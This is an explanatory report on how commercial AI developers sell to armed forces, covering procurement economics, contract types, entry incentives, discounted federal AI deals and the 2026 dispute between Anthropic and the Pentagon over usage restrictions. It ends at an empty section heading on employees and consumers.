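# How Commercial AI Firms Behave as Military Suppliers: Safety Practices, Procurement Incentives and Control over Use

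## How armed forces buy technology and how AI firms came to supply them

Commercial AI firms build general-purpose AI models and earn most of their revenue from civilian customers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They now also sell those models to armed forces, above all to the US Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, which has had "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. Arms makers have long designed products for a single customer and followed its rules, whereas software companies write their own terms of service and offer much the same terms to everyone. When an AI firm sells to the military, someone therefore has to settle who tests the product, who decides what the military may do with it, and what happens when the seller refuses. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to reach an agreement and ended up in court.

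### A market with one main buyer

Buying a fighter aircraft is very different from buying a laptop. A laptop buyer chooses among finished machines from a dozen makers, each with millions of other customers. When a defense ministry orders a new fighter, the aircraft does not exist yet, perhaps two companies could build it, and neither may sell it abroad without the government's permission.

Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. US federal contract spending passed $750 billion in fiscal year 2024, and the Pentagon accounts for about 60 percent of such spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026). Elmer Staats, who once ran Congress's audit office as Comptroller General, described a buyer that also behaves unlike an ordinary customer. In his remarks, which appear in Acquisition Talk's *Monopsony, bailouts,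 and regulations* (2019), this buyer starts the design itself, sometimes shields a seller from ruin so that the industry survives, and sometimes dictates how the seller manages its business.

Armed forces buy from few sellers, and the number fell after the Cold War. Carril and Duggan (2018), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, report that the five largest firms' share of defense contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000, mainly through mergers such as Lockheed's with Martin Marietta. They compared product markets in which the merging firms had held large shares with markets in which they had not. Where concentration rose more, the Pentagon awarded more of its money without competition and relied more on contracts that reimburse the seller's costs, but the cost of major weapons did not rise significantly. Carril and Duggan attribute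 this to the buyer's power, since a firm that will need the same customer again has reason not to overcharge it. They inferred this from the lack of a significant price rise and did not measure it directly. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on the seller having no other customers to turn to, which is not true of a firm with a large civilian business.

Unlike buyers of consumer goods, militaries also choose a weapons supplier before there is a product to inspect. Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems*, describe the usual sequence. Two firms, rarely more, compete for a contract to develop the system. The winner designs it, builds test units and then sells the military yearly batches for up to 20 years, usually with no rival bidder. Prices in those years stay above the competitive level. Dominy and colleagues regard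 the extra profit as useful, because the firm earns it batch by batch and could lose it if the Pentagon became dissatisfied and bought less. The firm therefore has a reason to deliver what the military wants even when the contract doesn't specify it, as will often happen when threats, technologies and prices change over two decades.

Secrecy makes all of this harder because the Pentagon knows more about the threats, the firm knows more about the technology, and neither can tell the other everything. Classified work also requires cleared staff and separate networks, and outsiders can seldom check the results. Politics adds further difficulty, since Congress approves the money and writes the procurement laws, and a military service can shrink an order or drop a program in the next budget. Rogerson (1994), in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, therefore looked for incentive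 problems inside the government as well as between the government and its suppliers.

People have long argued over whether defense buying can be called a market. In 1962 the Harvard researchers Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer held that a market in weapon systems was impossible. Acquisition Talk, which recounts their view, takes the milder position that something with market-like features could work. Driessnack (2025), in *Defense Market(s)*, thinks the current enthusiasm for commercial practices distracts from analyzing defense buying. That objection is stronger for aircraft and submarines than for a product that thousands of civilian companies already buy.

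### Who pays when costs run over

Most defense contracts are either fixed-price or cost-reimbursement. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum and the seller keeps whatever it does not spend. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a firm sells cybersecurity software for $100 million. It makes $10 million if the work costs $90 million and loses money if the work costs more than $100 million. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the seller's allowable costs, usually with a fee on top. If a missile-detection project has an estimated cost of $10 million and a fixed fee of $2 million, but the costs reach $13 million, the government pays $15 million, including the same $2 million fee.

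Incentive contracts lie in between, and a single formula covers the whole range:

profit = target profit + s × (target cost − actual cost)

Here s is the seller's share of any saving or overrun. At s = 1 the contract works like a fixed-price contract, and at s = 0 it works like cost plus a fixed fee. With a target cost of $900 million, a target profit of $100 million and s = 0.2, an overrun of $100 million cuts the seller's profit to $80 million.

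A fixed price rewards a firm for keeping costs down, but the firm can lose money if it has promised something nobody has built before. Boeing reported heavy losses on fixed-price contracts, including those for a tanker aircraft and a trainer. Governments have therefore tended to reimburse costs in early development and fix prices once production is steady. Federal rules forbid cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial products and services, so an AI firm that sells the Pentagon its standard product would normally do so at a fixed price. An executive order of 30 April 2026, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), makes fixed-price contracts the default across the government. The Pentagon's top leadership must now approve any other type of contract worth more than $100 million, except in emergencies and for research and early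 development on major systems.

The company that signs with the government is the prime contractor, and the companies it hires to do parts of the job are subcontractors. In defense writing, "contractor" can also mean an individual who works for the military through such a company (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). An AI firm can be a prime contractor or a subcontractor. The data company Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the US military uses for targeting, and licenses it to the Pentagon. The platform's tools include models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). The military can therefore use a model under a contract that the model's developer did not sign.

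### Other transaction agreements

Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard clauses on subjects such as accounting, audits and intellectual property. Commercial firms have complained about it for decades. Other transaction agreements are contracts exempt from most of those rules, used mainly for prototypes and to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work. The name comes from the law, which authorizes transactions "other than" the usual contracts and grants.

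Congress first gave this authority to the Pentagon's advanced research agency in 1989 and later extended it to the whole department. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how it works. The two sides negotiate each term from scratch. For a prototype, the Pentagon must normally meet one of several conditions, such as including a "nontraditional" contractor or having industry share the cost. If the Pentagon awarded the agreement through a competition and the prototype succeeds, it may move to production with the same firm without holding another competition.

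Spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition track, and in April the president told the department to prefer them more widely. It is less clear whether the agreements have brought in many newcomers. Microsoft, which counts as a nontraditional firm, received $1.7 billion over four years, and Lockheed Martin received $3.1 billion over the same period. GAO found that the Pentagon lacked full data on nontraditional firms' participation and did not systematically track which prototypes led to standard production contracts. It also warned of weaker oversight of costs and less transparency.

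For AI, having few preset contract terms matters more than speed, because the limits on what the military may do with a product also become negotiable.

### What an AI firm sells

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns its abilities from huge amounts of text, images and code, not from rules programmers write for each task. The same model can draft a letter, find a software bug or summarize intelligence reports, and its developer usually does not know in advance which of these a customer will want. By the time a defense ministry takes an interest, the firm has already built the model, mostly for other customers. The ministry then generally rents access to the model instead of owning it.

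Usage policies and safeguards can both limit that use. A usage policy is the supplier's contractual list of what customers may not do with the model. A safeguard is a technical measure that limits what the model does, such as training it to refuse certain requests or running separate software that monitors and blocks them.

Suppose an analyst asks a model to compile files on thousands of citizens, which the supplier's policy forbids. If there is no technical safeguard, the model does the work, and the firm can object, end the contract or sue only if it finds out. A safeguard can stop the request even if the contract permits it, either because the model refuses or because a filter blocks it. Safeguards can also fail, or block legitimate work. Policies and safeguards can be changed separately, so lawyers can remove a contract clause without altering anything the model learned in training.

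Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contractual limits. According to the summary of the appeals court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans." Descriptions of the case often confuse contractual limits with limits built into the model. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in a legal database, describes the company in one place as refusing to authorize certain uses by contract and in another as refusing to remove safety limitations from Claude. The difference matters in practice because an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, overrides the supplier's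 usage policy but does not by itself retrain the model.

### From military money to commercial money

For much of the Cold War, new technology came from government-funded research. Defense research shaped many technical fields, and the Pentagon's work on computer networks led to the internet. *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo, 2021) reports that the federal government paid for 65 percent of all research and development in the United States in 1960. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, estimates the federal share for 2024 at about 19 percent. Both figures include civilian and military research. The share fell because businesses increased their spending far faster to pursue large civilian markets in computing, software and, later, AI, not because the government cut its own.

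For a while the new technology companies and the Pentagon had little to do with each other. Apple had sales of $216 billion in 2016, of which $70,000 came directly from the Pentagon (Carrillo, *Commercial Dual-Use Technologies in Defense Acquisition Reform*, 2017). Google sold nothing directly to the Pentagon. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, an effort to use commercial AI to find targets and produce other battlefield intelligence, with Google as its main industry partner. By 2025 the Pentagon was calling its method a "commercial-first approach" (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025).

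Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest stage in the government's long loss of control over technology. They argue that government planners dictated terms to industry during the Second World War, but that from the late 1970s onward the government increasingly outsourced technology development and lost much of its own ability to build, maintain and manage technology. Their article is an opinion piece, and they concede that buying commercial products can save money and make use of private innovation. The change in bargaining position is harder to dispute. The Pentagon is still the most important customer for fighter aircraft, but it is one of many for AI models, though the only one that can declare a supplier a danger to national security.

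### Main events, 2018 to 2026

- 2018: Google withdraws from Project Maven after thousands of its employees protest.
- 14 July 2025: The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announces agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth at most $200 million.
- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- 26 February 2026: Anthropic refuses Hegseth's demand that it accept such a term, by Bot Mutiny's account.
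- 27 February 2026: Hegseth directs the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that its product endangers national security and that excludes it from covered contracts.
- Hours later: OpenAI makes its own deal with the Pentagon, as reported by Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*; Google's follows in the spring.
- 3–6 March 2026: Hegseth makes the formal determination, and the Pentagon orders Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days.
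- 27 August 2026: Rita Lin, a federal district judge, rules that the Pentagon acted illegally in punishing Anthropic.
- 25 September 2026: In a separate case under a different statute, a federal appeals court in Washington upholds Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one; Clearinghouse lists a request for rehearing on 13 October.

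## Why commercial firms enter the defense market or stay out

Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 and signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 2025. Few firms decide so publicly whether to work with the military. Most compare what they might earn from a military contract with what it would cost to win and carry out, and some conclude that civilian customers are easier to deal with.

### The entry calculation

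A firm can expect to gain from bidding for a military contract if

p × (V + S − C − L − R) > B

Here p is the chance of winning, and V is the profit from the contract before the costs specific to military work. S is the gain to the firm's civilian products, for example from what its engineers learn or from the prestige of the customer. C is the cost of complying with military rules, L is the value of any intellectual property the firm gives up, and R is the civilian business it loses by taking the work. B is the cost of bidding, which the firm pays whether it wins or not. Delay lowers V, because money that arrives in two years is worth less than money now. It also raises B, because the firm has to pay its staff while it waits.

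Suppose a start-up would spend $200,000 on a bid with a one-in-five chance of success. The contract would bring $1.5 million in profit before $500,000 in compliance costs. The expected gain is 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000, which only covers the cost of the bid. If winning would also bring $1 million in civilian profit, the expected gain doubles to $400,000 and the firm should bid. If winning would instead require the firm to hand over software it values at $300,000, the expected gain falls to $140,000 and the firm should stay out.

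A start-up may be unable to afford B, but a large AI developer can easily pay it, and V may be small compared with the developer's civilian sales. S and R grow with the civilian business, so they can determine whether such a firm enters the market. Most of the research covers start-ups, small firms and manufacturers, and it is most informative about bidding costs, delay and compliance, which probably matter least to OpenAI or Google.

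### What deters AI firms

The most direct evidence comes from Bowne's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. Bowne, a US military lawyer, identified 370 American firms whose AI products looked useful to the military. Managers at 111 of them completed a survey, and Bowne then interviewed 15 of these managers at length.

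Three-quarters of respondents had a positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer, but 88 percent agreed at least somewhat that competing for its contracts took more time and effort than competing for civilian ones. When asked what influenced their firms not to work with the Pentagon, 68 percent chose the length of the process, 60 percent its complexity and 35 percent intellectual property. Only 12 percent chose public perception and 8 percent ethical concerns.

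Bowne also asked which contract terms would rule out a deal. Of those who answered, 55 percent would refuse to give the government unlimited rights in their software or technical data, which would let it use the material for any purpose and pass it to others. Fifty-four percent would refuse to wait more than six months for funding after submitting a proposal, and 9 percent would refuse a deal if the military might use their product on a weapon.

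The low figures for ethics are weaker evidence than they appear because firms volunteered for the survey, and managers who objected to military work on principle had little reason to complete a 73-question survey from a Pentagon employee. About 77 percent of the firms had already carried out a Pentagon contract, and a quarter earned at least 70 percent of their revenue from such contracts. Bowne disclosed the Pentagon affiliation to participants and warns that the sample may not represent the industry. Ethical and business concerns are also hard to separate, since several interviewees worried about lethal uses mainly because civilian customers might object.

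About 84 percent of the firms were small enough to count as small businesses in federal contracting, and they answered before general-purpose chatbots became a large industry. A six-month wait can use up a start-up's money but not Google's. Delay can still hurt a large supplier, though. A director at one very large technology company told Bowne that a contract took so many years to arrive that the hardware in the proposal was out of date. A firm that rents out a model over a network has less of this problem if the contract lets it substitute newer versions.

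The interviews also give some idea of S. An executive at a large business-software company valued a Pentagon contract above an equally large one with a global retailer, because other buyers would take it as proof of security. The head of a start-up would accept a thin profit on military work for the same reason and expected to earn ten times as much from civilian customers. In the survey, 56 percent chose the customer's credibility as a reason to work with the Pentagon, and 57 percent chose profit. This finding probably applies to AI developers that sell to banks and hospitals, because those customers also care about security. It applies less to a developer that is already well known.

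### What small firms and hardware makers find hard

A larger survey found that what companies want from the government depends on where their revenue comes from. *Shining a Light on the Defense Department's Industrial Base Problems* (Decker and Sheinbaum, *Texas National Security Review*, 2024) reports 859 responses collected in October and November 2023. Among companies with civilian revenue, 67 percent ranked contract size first or second among the things they wanted from the government. Companies that depended on the government cared most about getting contracts faster. This fits the choice firms face when deciding whether to enter the defense market. A firm with other income can wait, but it needs a contract large enough to justify moving engineers away from civilian work.

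Forty-four percent of respondents named access to classified places and networks as the top barrier, more than chose any other. Licenses and certifications came next at 18 percent. A newcomer needs a government customer to sponsor its security clearance, but it often needs the clearance before it can talk to that customer. Certification poses a similar problem, because companies often need a contract before they can apply, but the Pentagon requires the certificates before it awards a production contract.

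The answers on intellectual property resemble those Bowne received. Two-thirds of respondents would accept "government purpose rights," which let the government share the material with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use. Only 27 percent were open to giving unlimited rights. In Bowne's survey, 28 percent would refuse a contract that required government purpose rights, and about twice as many would refuse one that required unlimited rights. Decker and Sheinbaum suspect that many firms don't understand how much government purpose rights could reduce their later defense profits.

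The survey drew heavily on networks of companies that had won small-business research awards, and 87 percent of respondents had earned federal research money. A third sold hardware, and some of their problems, such as airworthiness certificates that can cost more than $2 million, don't apply to chatbot developers. But an AI developer also needs permission to run its product on government networks, and cleared staff to support classified users. A well-known developer can sell through a company that already has the clearances, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when Palantir built their models into the Maven Smart System. The intellectual property problem is also different for a firm that rents out access to its model. The firm does not hand over the model itself, so L stays small unless the military demands its own copy or the right to alter it.

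In *Process Innovation Pilots*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, Kamp (2025) compares three views of the barriers to entry. Michael Porter, in his general theory of competition, emphasizes scale, capital and the customer's cost of switching. The Pentagon's own list includes low margins, unpredictable demand and made-to-order requirements. Small firms complain of slow awards, irregular cash flow, the cost of cybersecurity and the risk that their intellectual property will reach competitors.

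Kamp then looked for these barriers in spending data. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the government put almost all defense contract actions out to competition but awarded nearly 45 percent of the money without it, so newcomers had no chance at much of the spending. Kamp also counted 4,632 small firms that won at least one award between 2015 and 2025 from the Pentagon's share of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which reserves federal research money for small companies. In a typical year, only about one in five of them received an award. Kamp concludes that such firms need a second market or very energetic salespeople to survive. Commercial AI firms have a second market by definition, so the barrier that puts many defense start-ups out of business hardly affects them.

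### A guaranteed market for research

Military contracts can also change what a firm does once it has entered. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) argues that a firm may pay for research with no obvious civilian use if success leads to a large government order. A firm that wins a research contract is then well placed to win the production contract, which the government has often awarded without competition. The paper's main example is the laser. The armed forces funded rival teams, a military contractor demonstrated the first laser in 1960, and by 1969 the Pentagon accounted for 63 percent of laser purchases. Civilian uses such as supermarket scanners and optical discs came much later.

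To estimate how government contracts affect companies' scientific publications and patents, Belenzon and Cioaca matched $2.3 trillion in contracts from four federal departments, including the Pentagon, to 4,323 publicly traded manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. A simple comparison could mislead because the government might favor booming fields or prop up struggling ones. They therefore relied on industry-wide shifts in government buying and the reallocation of spending after the Cold War, which no single firm could have caused. An extra $5 million in research and development contracts led to about one more scientific publication, but they found no effect on patents.

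The effect was strongest for research that rivals built on but the firms did not use in their own inventions, the kind with the weakest private rewards. It faded as the government turned toward products already proven in civilian markets. Research and development fell from 25 percent of the sample's contract dollars in 1998 to 7 percent in 2015, while purchases on commercial terms rose from 6 to 14 percent. Belenzon and Cioaca think this change helped drive corporations out of scientific research.

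If guaranteed military orders spur research by making up for missing civilian demand, they explain little of the research at OpenAI or Google, because general-purpose models have enormous civilian demand. The evidence for this mechanism also covers only manufacturers and ends in 2015. Guaranteed orders could still matter for narrow military problems that few civilian customers share, such as recognizing submarines in sonar recordings. The Pentagon's "commercial-first" approach makes entry easier for firms with finished products but does little to reward work on such problems.

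### Letting firms propose the product

The Pentagon can also attract firms by changing what it asks for. In an ordinary solicitation, the military specifies the technology it wants. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example of an Air Force request for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018 the Air Force also began running open competitions, in which small firms could propose whatever technology they thought it needed.

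*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using a regression discontinuity design, which sets firms that narrowly won a competition against firms that narrowly lost the same one. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the award. A simple comparison of all winners with all losers could mislead, since the winners probably had better ideas to begin with. The paper's 2022 version used administrative data from 2003 to 2019.

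*Opening up Military Innovation* finds that winning an open award led to more military adoption, measured by later defense contracts from outside the small-business program, and more commercial innovation, measured by venture capital funding and patents. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology but tied firms more closely to the award program.

This is better evidence on cause and effect than any survey of managers' opinions, but it concerns small research awards to small companies. A modest award can pay a start-up's engineers and reassure its investors, but it would do neither for a developer that already raises billions. The point about specifications applies better to such a developer. A commercial AI firm has a finished product and is looking for uses for it, so an open invitation suits it better than a detailed military specification. Almost 62 percent of Bowne's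 respondents agreed or strongly agreed that they would rather devise a solution than follow the customer's specifications.

### Easier entry brings different firms

Open competitions attracted applicants that were almost 10 years younger on average, half the size and less likely to have worked with the Pentagon before than applicants to other competitions, according to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2021). Kamp, who works for DARPA's director, describes a similar result from a pilot that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran for projects combining AI and biotechnology. The agency invited 77 proposers to pitch in person and made 42 awards, nearly 70 percent of them to firms or groups new to it. The awards were small, at less than $300,000 each, and carried no promise of a production contract. The pilot shows that a fast process can bring in newcomers, but it does not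 show whether they stay.

A rule changes which firms take part, which economists call selection, as well as how those firms behave. Selection complicates any claim that easier rules improve results, because the better results might come from better applicants. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness also mattered apart from the firms it attracted.

Which firms enter the market should also affect what terms suppliers will accept later. Suppose the Pentagon cuts compliance costs by $300,000. The firms that start bidding as a result are those for which it was previously not quite worthwhile, perhaps because they had good civilian alternatives, valuable software to protect or customers who might object. If the terms then get worse, these firms are among the first with a reason to leave. Money already spent on clearances or a special military version may keep them in, since they can't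 recover it by leaving, but they still have much less to lose than a company that built its whole business around the Pentagon.

Newcomers also have expectations about contract terms and what they will be asked to build. Bowne's interviewees generally preferred other transaction agreements because they could negotiate the terms, and several complained that officials put standard clauses back in. An interviewee from a large firm was happy to provide translation or image recognition and let the military decide how to apply it, but would probably refuse to build something only a military could use. The interviewee compared this to a carmaker that will sell the army cars but not tanks. A firm that enters on this understanding expects to sell the military its ordinary product, largely on its ordinary terms.

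Anthropic's case fits the pattern. It signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 and within months faced a demand to drop its remaining contractual limits. But OpenAI and Google also signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025 and made further deals in 2026, so how a firm enters does not determine how it will respond. Howell and colleagues measured contracts, investment and patents, but not the terms that newcomers later accepted. It is therefore reasonable to predict from the entry calculation that easier entry brings in less compliant suppliers, but none of these studies has tested that prediction.

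### Selling to the government for a dollar or less

In August and September 2025, several AI developers offered their products to the whole federal government for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, arranged the deals under a program called OneGov. The deals show how much revenue a firm will give up to gain government users, though they were not military contracts.

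People often describe them as dollar deals, though only two of the four leading developers charged a dollar. GSA (2025) announced a price of $1 per agency for OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and the trade outlet MeriTalk reported the same price for Anthropic. Google's price was 47 cents in GSA's August announcement, and xAI's was 42 cents in GSA's September announcement. By November 2026 two of the offers had changed, according to the price list on GSA's *Buy SI* page:

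| Developer | Price per agency in 2025 | Offer in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | $0.42 until March 2027 |

At these prices the firm loses money at first, because it must pay for the computing power used to answer every question an official asks. It must therefore expect some later return, the simplest being that officials will get used to the product and their agencies will pay full price. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, a GSA official told reporters, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

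A firm may also gain a way into more sensitive work. The xAI deal offered agencies a path to versions of Grok with higher security approvals, including the Pentagon's, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025). Decker and Sheinbaum's respondents complained about such approvals as a barrier, and a firm that obtains them for one customer can use them to approach others. Firms also have a defensive motive for discounting. Once OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for a dollar, a rival that charged full price risked losing government users before it could compete for them.

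Very low prices also affect which firms enter the market, but they favor different firms than open competitions do. Only a company with plenty of cash can serve a large part of the government at a loss, so a small developer with an equally good product would struggle to match a price of 42 cents. The government may therefore save money now but have fewer suppliers to choose from later.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, expects the low prices to cost the government more later. In remarks and a paper that FedScoop quotes, Tillipman argues that agencies will get used to the products, find them hard to give up, and lose bargaining power at renewal. The Federal Acquisition Regulation includes a warning against suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract.

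The renewals so far only partly support this. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced its flat fee with usage-based charges in September 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the company waived the license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halved the price of usage. For an agency with 10,000 users, the waived fee alone would come to $1.8 million a year. OpenAI now earns more when officials use its models more, which is what a firm would want after a year of nearly free access. But the 50 percent discount lasts more than two years, which suggests that agencies are not locked in. They can choose among several developers with similar products, and OpenAI may still be discounting to keep them.

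A firm shut out of military work can evidently still sell to other parts of the same government. Anthropic offered federal agencies new terms on 27 October 2026, with a 40 percent discount and no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). A federal appeals court had upheld the company's exclusion from covered Pentagon contracts a month earlier.

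## How much defense revenue matters to an AI firm

The Pentagon directly supplied little of Anthropic's revenue even before it excluded the company. The agreement of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $25 million a quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion for the same quarter of 2026. At that rate, the agreement could supply at most about 1.8 percent of revenue in the first of those quarters and 0.15 percent in the second.

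Palantir depends far more on governments. US agencies paid it $953 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 41 percent of its revenue, according to Gerut's *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026). Including foreign governments raises the share to about half, based on figures in 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's earnings call. Not all of this is military money, because the US figure covers every federal agency. Palantir's sales to American companies overtook its sales to the US government for the first time that quarter, but US agencies' share of its revenue was roughly the same as a year earlier, when they paid $486 million of about $1.2 billion.

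If the US government stopped buying from Palantir, the company would have to shrink. By contrast, losing $25 million a quarter would barely affect the finances of Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Exposure through other customers

The direct share leaves out what an AI firm earns from companies that depend on the Pentagon. Suppose a software company earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and pays Anthropic $5 million, of which $1 million is for work on Pentagon contracts. If the Pentagon tells its suppliers to stop dealing with Anthropic, the software company will give up a convenient AI model rather than lose $500 million. Anthropic loses $1 million if the order covers only Pentagon work and $5 million if it covers everything.

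Both kinds of order appeared in early 2026. On 27 February Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed excluded Anthropic only from contracts involving national security systems, according to Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic told customers that the designation applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract.

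Many companies acted before they knew which reading was right. Defense contractors were already reviewing their use of Claude before Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and many were looking for a way to drop it. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said that member companies needed to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

The dispute also damaged Anthropic's relations with customers who had no part in it. President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within days the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and others were removing it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for work it did for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors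 raised similar concerns.

Anthropic told the court that if the full measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars." Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the most that the July 2025 agreement could have paid. Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a judge for protection, so it had reason to emphasize the harm. The growth rates that Nolan reports imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so a loss of $3 billion would be about 9 percent of that.

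Lin wrote that the measures threatened to cripple the company. In April, however, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion and called the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm," according to Clearinghouse. The appeals judges were weighing one company's losses against the military's needs during a war, whereas Lin was asking whether the punishment would frighten a company out of speaking. The appeals court's description of the financial harm looks more accurate, because a loss of several billion dollars would have hurt Anthropic badly without putting it out of business.

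The government can also disrupt an AI firm's service to its customers through regulation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions and the models returned. It is not clear that the Pentagon dispute contributed to the restrictions, but a firm considering whether to refuse the Pentagon now has to consider that refusing might lead to similar ones.

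Investors also have to allow for the dispute. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. A 1 percent fall would be about $10 billion, or 50 times the agreement's ceiling. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the warnings that the company gave prospective shareholders in its prospectus. Anthropic said the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection, and that its reputation could suffer however the litigation ended. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not indicate how large the loss might be.

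### A rule for when a firm gives way

A firm that compares expected gains and losses will drop a restriction on military use if

R + qP ≥ c

R is the profit the firm expects from the contract. P is the profit it would lose if penalized for refusing, including profit from other customers. q is the chance that the government imposes the penalty and the courts leave it in place. c is the cost of dropping the restriction, including losses from employees resigning and customers leaving, and the value the firm's leaders place on preventing a use they think is wrong or dangerous. Nobody can price that value exactly, but one can think of it as the profit the leaders would give up to keep the restriction.

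The rule follows from comparing the firm's two choices. If it accepts the government's terms, it gains R − c. If it refuses, it loses the contract and can expect to lose qP. Accepting is at least as good when R − c ≥ −qP, or R + qP ≥ c.

In an example with invented numbers, a $200 million contract would bring a firm $40 million in profit, but dropping the restriction would cost it $300 million, so the firm keeps the restriction. At the same profit margin, the contract would have to be worth more than $1.5 billion for the firm to drop it. If the government also threatens a penalty that would cost the firm $2 billion, and the firm's lawyers see a 25 percent chance that it will be upheld, the expected cost of keeping the restriction under the original contract rises to $540 million (40 + 0.25 × 2,000), and the firm drops it.

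In this example, the firm concedes whenever the penalty has at least a 13 percent chance of being upheld, so the government can get what it wants with a threat that would probably fail in court. This calculation understates the pressure on the firm, because customers who switch to a competitor in March may not come back when a judge rules for the firm in August.

But P is lost profit, which is normally much smaller than the lost revenue Anthropic described in court. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent for the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, $3 billion in lost sales would mean about $450 million in lost profit. The real figure could be higher, since a company must still pay its researchers after a customer leaves. It could be lower, because Anthropic was buying expensive short-term computing power to meet demand, and departing customers would have freed some of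 its capacity for others.

Anthropic's refusal in February implies that its leaders thought c was larger than R + qP, but not why. In its response to Hegseth, Anthropic wrote that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position, which amounts to saying c had no limit. It also called the designation legally unsound, which suggests that it expected to win in court and so thought q was low, making it easier to refuse.

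A firm may also value some usage restrictions more than others. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, which evidently mattered far more to it than some of the others.

Anthropic's legal structure lets its leaders weigh non-financial harms. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that once the company sells shares to the public, its founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake will generally be able to choose most of the board. Outside shareholders would find it hard to force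 the company to accept a profitable contract, and equally hard to stop the founders from accepting one.

### Employees and consumers

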